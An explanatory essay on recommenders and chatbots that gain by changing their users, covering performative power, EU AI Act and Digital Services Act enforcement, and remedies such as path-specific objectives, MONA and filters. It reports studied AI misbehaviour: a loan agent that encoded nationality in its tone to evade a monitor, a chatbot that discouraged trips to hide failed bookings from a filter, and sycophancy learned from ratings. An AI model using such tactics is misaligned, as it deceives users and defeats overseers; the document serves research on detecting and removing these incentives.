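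*Performative Power* (2022), by Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, proposes a measure of a platform's ability to change people, intended partly for competition authorities. Let z(u) be the data describing user u under the present system, and z_f(u) the data that would describe the same user if the platform took action f. Performative power is the largest value, over all the actions open to the platform, of

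(1/N) · Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where N is the number of users, the sum runs over all of them and dist is whatever measure of distance the auditor chooses. Suppose the data record minutes of political video per day, and the platform could adopt three new rankings. If these would move users by an average of 2, 5 and 9 minutes, its performative power is 9.

The effect of any action the platform could take gives a lower limit on its performative power, so an auditor doesn't have to find the most powerful one. If the platform could do what Piccardi and colleagues did with their extension, its power over those users' feelings was at least about two points. But an experiment can find no average effect even when users' opinions have changed a lot. If a new ranking moves half the users up by 5 points and the other half down by 5, the average opinion stays the same, although the average user has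 moved 5 points. Experiments such as the one on Facebook therefore can't show that performative power is low unless researchers also look for groups that moved in opposite directions.

Hardt and colleagues prove that when performative power is low and the loss doesn't change too sharply with the data, a firm gains little by taking account of its effect on people instead of just predicting them well. High performative power doesn't prove that the firm would gain much, because a platform might be able to change people a lot without earning anything from it. An effective language course also counts towards performative power in the same way as a feed that radicalises people.

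Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Hardt later applied the idea to Google Search in *An Engine Not a Camera* (2024). Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and the researchers measured how this changed what people clicked. Clicks are much easier to measure than beliefs. To audit a chatbot, the auditor would first have to choose an outcome to measure, such as spending or trust in a political party, and the result could depend on that choice.

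### The European prohibition

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers AI systems used "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. A regulator must also establish several other conditions:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The distortion works by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
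- It causes them to take a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
- This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

Evidence of an incentive is most useful for proving the objective. A company could answer that its objective was viewing time and that any distortion was a by-product. The regulator might reply that the system gained viewing time by distorting people's choices. It could also rely on the words "or the effect" and prove the effect instead, without having to prove a purpose at this point. For manipulative techniques, however, the word "purposefully" makes purpose an issue again.

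While the law was still a draft, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* to identify purposeful manipulation by looking for an incentive, behaviour that looks planned to serve it, and covertness. As they admit, covertness is an imperfect sign, and requiring it could exclude the overt guilt trips in companion apps.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because it can game the human feedback used to train it, without its provider intending this. So a system that pursues an incentive to manipulate could meet the legal test for manipulation even if none of its engineers intended it to. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the law.

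Harm is a harder condition to meet. The Act's preamble says that harm can build up over time, but that common and legitimate commercial practices, including lawful advertising, shouldn't in themselves count as harmful manipulation. Keeping someone in an app for another 82 seconds would hardly qualify as significant harm. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2023), in *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, wanted the law to count harm to people's time and autonomy, which would have made such a case easier, but the final text mentions neither.

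Slow changes pose another difficulty. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman argued for protecting preferences as well as behaviour, because a system could change what someone wants now and affect what they do much later. The final article still refers to behaviour, so a regulator would have to connect the early change to a particular later decision. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, expects the Act to do little about chatbots that worsen a person's mental health over months of seemingly insignificant conversations. He also doubts that telling people they are talking to a machine will help, since they can become attached to it anyway.

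The ChatGPT update shows that documenting an incentive is far from proving a breach. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died, but not all of these cases involve the April update. A regulator would need to connect particular replies to particular decisions, show that the replies had impaired the person's judgement, and estimate what the person would have done otherwise. OpenAI's admissions about its reward signals would support only part of the regulator's case.

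### Getting access to the evidence

Since August 2025 authorities have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices. National market surveillance authorities can demand documents and data. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, including by requesting access to a model to evaluate it. The accompanying code of practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess.

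Outside researchers depend mainly on another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators can require these companies to explain how their recommenders work and how they test them. Since 29 October 2025, researchers approved by a national authority have also been able to request non-public data to study systemic risks. A company can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or endanger security. For an audit of incentives, the most useful requests would cover past A/B tests, including the metrics the company used to judge them and any measurements of users' wellbeing.

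The Commission has begun to enforce this law. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to public data. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including autoplay and its personalised recommender, broke the same law. That case concerns the risks of the design, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that TikTok manipulated anyone into a particular decision, which may often make this route easier than using Article 5.

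The Digital Services Act applies to chatbots only where they count as one of the services it regulates. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold. Most companion apps are much smaller. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies in September 2025, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.ai's developer, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm. The order gives outside researchers no right to see the answers. Researchers can still ask volunteers to donate their conversations or install a browser extension, which may reveal what a chatbot does to its users but not what its developers rewarded.

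## Removing the incentive and checking that it is gone

Developers who find that a system gains by changing its users can respond in three ways, which promise different things:

- **Remove the incentive.** The developers change the reward so that influence on users no longer raises it. Even a very capable system that looks far ahead then has nothing to gain from influence, though it may still change people by accident.
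- **Hide the incentive.** Influence would still raise the score, but the developers arrange training so that the learner never connects the two. This lasts only until some other change to the training procedure reveals the connection.
- **Penalise the influence.** The system loses reward when its users change more than some standard allows. This can reduce accidental changes too, but it gives the system a reason to keep people as they are.

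Krueger and colleagues think it is often better for a system to have no incentive to change users' preferences than to have an incentive to preserve them, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence. A news app penalised for changing readers' preferences might lose reward when a reader learned something that changed what she wanted to read.

### Leaving the user's change out of the reward

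*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives the most fully worked-out method of removing the incentive. It starts by dividing the state of the world into delicate and robust parts. A part is delicate if it is both subtle, meaning hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are delicate because designers may have no defensible ranking of beliefs to put into a reward, and a system that set out to change beliefs could do a lot of damage. A video service's bandwidth use is robust because designers know what it costs and can subtract that cost from the system's reward.

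It isn't enough to leave beliefs out of the reward function, because clicks depend on beliefs and the reward counts clicks. A path-specific objective instead changes how the developers calculate the reward for each action:

1. They choose a default action, such as what a recommender they trust would have shown.
2. They predict the course the delicate state would take after the default action.
3. They calculate the reward the real action would earn if the delicate state followed that default course, while everything else responded to the real action.
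4. They train the system on that reward.

If a is the action, ā the default and Z the delicate state, ordinary training maximises U(a, Z(a)) and the new objective maximises U(a, Z(ā)). The new objective uses the nested counterfactual that defines a control incentive as the training reward. In the earlier example of a recommender that acts twice, holding the reader's tastes at their unchanged value reduced the polarising item's total to 1.1, below the balanced item's 1.2, so a recommender trained this way would not change her tastes.

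### The ice-cream example

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round is slow, so little ice cream is left. The short way is fast, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. Their position is the delicate state, which the agent could change by knocking them into the water.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
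|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1, task ends | Reward 1, task ends |
| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, task ends |
| Barge | Reward 0, person falls in | Reward 0, person stays in |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns a reward of 10. The corrected agent calculates its rewards as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. In that calculation, pushing the person doesn't unblock the short way, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1.

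In this example, the designers could have fined the agent 11 for barging, which would bring the ordinary agent's total down to −1. The method is for cases where nobody knows what the fine should be, such as a change in someone's political views. It also makes the agent score worse on the reward the designers wrote down. This is acceptable because the premise is that the written reward leaves out something they care about.

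The corrected agent still responds to where the person actually is. Suppose it is clumsy and takes a random action 10% of the time. If it accidentally knocks the person into the river, it then takes the short way, because the person will be in the river whatever it does next. Its average reward rises to 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty for its accidents. Farquhar and colleagues regard this behaviour as desirable in many cases, but it is more troubling in a recommender. The corrected objective stops the recommender from setting out to create a taste, but not from earning reward by serving one that already exists. If a viewer happens to develop a taste for political rants, the recommender will serve that taste as readily as any other, and the rants may strengthen it.

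### Choosing and estimating the default course

The developers need a prediction of how users would have changed after the default action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get one:

- **A policy baseline** simulates how the delicate state would develop under a different policy, such as a random feed. They consider this the most principled choice, but it needs a good simulation of the whole system.
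- **A state baseline** uses a rule for how the state usually develops, such as a gradual strengthening of existing tastes. It suits cases where the developers know the usual trend but can't simulate the system.
- **A fixed state** holds the delicate state at a recorded value. It is the easiest to calculate and works best when people would have changed little anyway.

Whichever they use, the default course must not depend on the system's own action, even indirectly. A company would break this rule if it re-estimated the "natural" course each month from users its recommender had already influenced. This could restore the incentive, just as refitting a preference model can.

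Developers can't in general measure the path-specific reward by experiment, even with unlimited users. Suppose today's articles affect how often a reader opens the app next week. That habit affects her later clicks directly, which the developers want to count, and also by changing how partisan she becomes, which they don't want to count. To calculate the reward, they need to know how much she would click if she had the habit today's articles would produce, but the partisanship she would have developed with the habit the default would have produced. No reader can have both habits at once. A randomised trial can show the average outcomes for a group that gets the articles and a group that gets the default, but it can't show how the two outcomes would combine in one person.

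The problem disappears for effects that take only one step, and in a simulator, where developers can run the same simulated reader twice and combine the results. With real people, developers need extra assumptions that they can't check by experiment. A wrong estimate doesn't restore the incentive if the estimated course doesn't depend on the action, because the system still gains nothing by influencing the delicate state. The errors do distort which articles the system prefers.

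### Drift that remains without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, using 100 random starting points. They treated readers' interests as delicate, but not readers' loyalty to the site, reasoning that a site may fairly earn loyalty by giving good service. The recommenders still learned from clicks in the ordinary way, but the outer loop now scored each one as if its readers' interests had followed the default course.

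All three baselines reduced the drift in readers' interests by similar amounts, with the policy baseline doing slightly better. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15% longer. Loyalty shifted about as fast as before, as the researchers intended. A news site that used the same remedy could therefore still gain by driving away its moderate readers. Developers who object to that would have to treat loyalty as delicate too.

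The drift slowed but did not stop, because some drift happens without any incentive to cause it. In this simulation readers become more interested in whatever they see, so even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift. Accurate recommenders caused more, because they repeatedly showed each type of reader the same topics.

Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues' method suits states that are manipulable but stable, so they can withstand accidents but not attacks. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They also point out that making users type a project's name before deleting it prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker.

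One feed that radicalises its readers without any incentive to do so is enough to disprove stability, but no number of harmless feeds can prove it. By definition, some sequence of actions can seriously damage a manipulable state, and a system with no incentive could produce that sequence by chance. Stability is therefore a matter of degree, and developers have to estimate it separately for each product.

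Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already think for themselves under pressure from many directions. But they add that if the articles a person finds most interesting are also the ones that would radicalise them, a recommender that only looks for interesting articles will still radicalise them. The experiment on X, in which seven weeks of the algorithmic feed shifted some political opinions, is another reason to doubt that these beliefs are stable, although nobody outside the company knows whether that algorithm had an incentive to shift them.

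The method also has practical limits. The developers must know the causal graph and observe at least part of the delicate state, and beliefs are hard to observe. They must also decide which changes in people count as delicate, which is an ethical decision.

### Hiding the incentive

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which trains several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After each step, every learner moves to a different copy. A learner that gives up reward now to improve its environment leaves the benefit to the rival that occupies it next, so selection no longer favours that behaviour. If there are more learners than steps between selections, the next selection happens before any learner returns to an environment it has influenced.

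In both unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in learners without an outer loop. The main exception was a small population with very frequent selection. With ten learners and selection after every step, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma test.

Context swapping did not work on the simulated news site. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the experiment, readers' interests drifted less at first, because moving between groups of readers slowed the recommenders' learning. But practice with many groups eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and more accurate recommenders caused more drift. Farquhar and colleagues point to two further weaknesses. The learners eventually return to environments they have influenced, so the incentive is weaker but not gone, and the environments become less alike over time, so they stop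 being good substitutes. The unit tests did not reveal these problems because they measure whether a learner pursues a hidden incentive, not how much a population of readers changes as a side effect of good predictions.

Shortening the horizon is the more common way to hide an incentive. Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish three effects it can have. First, a system can't learn a form of influence that takes more steps than its horizon covers. Second, it has less time to recover any reward it gives up at the start to influence users. Both of these effects reduce the incentive. The third can increase it, because a system with a short horizon also doesn't account for reward that the influence will make it lose later. Clickbait is an example, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it.

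So no single horizon is safe for every kind of influence. A short horizon makes sense if the main worry is slow persuasion and the developers have another protection against clickbait and flattery. They also need to check that their launch decisions don't bring back the incentive that the short horizon hid.

### Frozen models and penalties

As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding a system for satisfying a frozen model of the user's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues show that this is a path-specific objective with a fixed state. This objective removes the direct incentive to change the user, but the frozen model goes out of date, and the system may hold people to their old preferences.

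Carroll and colleagues point out that regular updates, the seemingly obvious remedy, may not help someone the system has already locked in. If a man already believed conspiracy theories when the developers built the model, and the system has shown him more ever since, he will ask for them again after an update.

Penalties act directly on the measured change. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues trained a penalised recommender that was rewarded most for items that suited users' current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. With a long horizon, the distance between users' preferences and the course they would have taken with a random feed was 8.58 without the penalty and 0.71 with it.

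The same penalty did far less with a short horizon, reducing the myopic recommender's distance only from 3.70 to 3.10 (calculated from the published averages). Avoiding a shift in tastes requires planning, because today's list of items affects what the user will want several steps later, and a myopic recommender can't take that into account. Developers who combine a short horizon with a penalty may therefore find that the short horizon weakens the penalty.

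A penalty also depends on the accuracy of the measure behind it. In practice developers would train the recommender on a learned model of users, and Carroll and colleagues tested this as well. Judged by the simulated users' true preferences, the penalised recommender did almost as well when trained on the learned model as when trained on the users directly, scoring 15.52 against 16.05 on the sum of the three measures. But the learned model's own estimates depended on whether it had also served as the training ground:

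| Long-horizon recommender | Trained on | True score | Learned model's estimate | Estimate minus truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Users directly | 6.33 | 8.91 | +2.58 |
| No penalty | Learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 | +3.81 |
| With penalty | Users directly | 16.05 | 14.87 | −1.18 |
| With penalty | Learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 | −0.37 |

In both pairs, training on the learned model moved that model's estimate upwards relative to the truth. Without a penalty, the estimate became less accurate, at more than twice the true score. With a penalty, the estimate had been too low, so the shift brought it closer to the truth. Two pairs can't establish a general rule, but one would expect an upward shift if a system learns to exploit errors in the model used to train it. Checking the result with the same model could therefore give an overly favourable answer.

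### Approval instead of outcomes

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) is the nearest equivalent to these remedies for language models that act over many steps. It replaces the rewards from later steps with an overseer's judgement of each step, so the agent can still learn to plan, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows the benefit of removing the incentive and how easily a developer could miss the problem. An agent built on Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

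With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing. The agent had learned to hide the information in its tone. It called a Welsh teacher's debts low, but described the same figures as a cause for concern when the applicant was English. The researchers exposed this by changing only the nationality on each application, which greatly reduced the ordinary agent's performance but hardly affected the MONA agent's. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

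The experiment doesn't show that the monitor caused the agent to hide nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still concealed it. They suspect the model tended not to mention nationality even before training.

MONA fails if the approval depends on what happens after a step. The researchers tested this by replacing the overseer's judgement with the result of a loan decision made by a frozen copy of the model. The agent again learned to encode nationality in its tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. The same could happen with a companion chatbot. If reviewers scored each reply on how helpful it looked, the chatbot would gain nothing from making a user dependent on it over several weeks. But if the company trained its reviewers on data about which replies had brought users back, their approval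 would reward dependence again.

The method also can't prevent flattery that earns approval within a single step. For that, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose almost the opposite remedy, showing raters a simulation of what a reply leads to before they rate it. Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on outcomes can bring back multi-step strategies. A developer worried about both problems has to decide which is more likely in the product, or look for a way to help raters judge single replies without showing them the consequences.

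An agent trained with MONA won't discover good strategies if its overseer can't see why they are good, and it will usually earn less measured reward. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended MONA for the systems of the time only where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. They advised other developers to improve their monitoring first. Agents have become much more capable since then, so that advice needs to be reassessed.

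### Safety data and filters

Adding safety examples to the training or filtering out bad conversations does not change the incentive, because users still reward the same behaviour. Many developers would try these simpler measures first, and Williams and colleagues tried both on the chatbots they had trained on simulated users' ratings.

The researchers first mixed two public collections of safety data into every round of training. Even when this data made up as much as 75% of the training data, the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour fell only a little. But the mixture did improve the chatbots' scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy worked.

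For the filters, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and removed harmful ones from the training data, whatever the user's rating. The researchers tried four versions:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour;
- a written set of principles to apply;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with removal of anything above 2;
- the general instruction again, but with the removed conversations used as examples of what not to do.

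The filters often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining the advantages of two versions didn't reliably help. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying that a booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The filter could detect lies but often missed discouraging remarks. Users who gave up on the trip never found out that the booking tool had failed, whereas they would probably have discovered the lies eventually, so the filtered chatbot may have been harder to catch than the original.

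The therapy and politics results are more surprising, because there the filter did recognise most of the harmful conversations. The chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. The filter had classified each of those as acceptable, but together they still rewarded the chatbot for agreeing with the user.

### Checking a remedy

In several of these experiments, a system looked better than it was on the measure it had been trained on, or on something close to it. The loan agent satisfied its monitor, safety data improved the benchmark scores, and the learned user model overrated the unpenalised recommender trained on it. Changing the nationality on the applications worked as a check because nothing in training had rewarded the agent for passing it. An assessor should therefore test every remedy with something that played no part in producing it. The checks below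 run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive, and only the last exposes real users to the system:

1. **Redraw the causal diagram with the remedy in it.** The diagram should include whatever supplies the default course, the frozen model or the approval, and how often the developers update it. If a path runs from the system's actions through its users to any of these, and from there to a later reward, the incentive may be back.
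2. **Rerun the unit tests with the real selection procedure.** This matters most for a remedy that only hides the incentive. The tests should use the company's own interval and number of candidates, since context swapping gave its worst result with a small population and frequent selection.
3. **Train two versions that differ only in the remedy, and compare how much each changes simulated users.** The simulator should not be the one that trained either version, and the measure of change should not be the one in the penalty. A random recommender shows how much change would happen anyway. If the corrected version still changes people in harmful ways, the state may not be stable, and removing the incentive won't be enough.
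4. **Change whether influence pays.** For a recommender, this means training another copy on simulated users whose tastes never change. For a chatbot, the tester can describe a customer who can't cancel. A corrected system should behave much the same whether or not influence would pay.
5. **Read conversations like those in training.** The developers should set these aside beforehand and examine each group of users separately. The judge should not be the model that did the filtering, because it would miss the same things again. Nor should it work only from a list of the old tactics, since a chatbot that has stopped lying may have found a substitute.
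6. **Release the system to a small random group and compare them with similar users who don't have it.** The comparison should cover beliefs, preferences or wellbeing as well as engagement, and last long enough for slow changes to appear.

The developers need to repeat the relevant checks whenever they change the horizon, the retraining schedule or how they choose among versions. They should also keep some tests in reserve. If a system fails a check and the developers add the failures to its training data, passing the same check later will be much weaker evidence, so they will need a different check.
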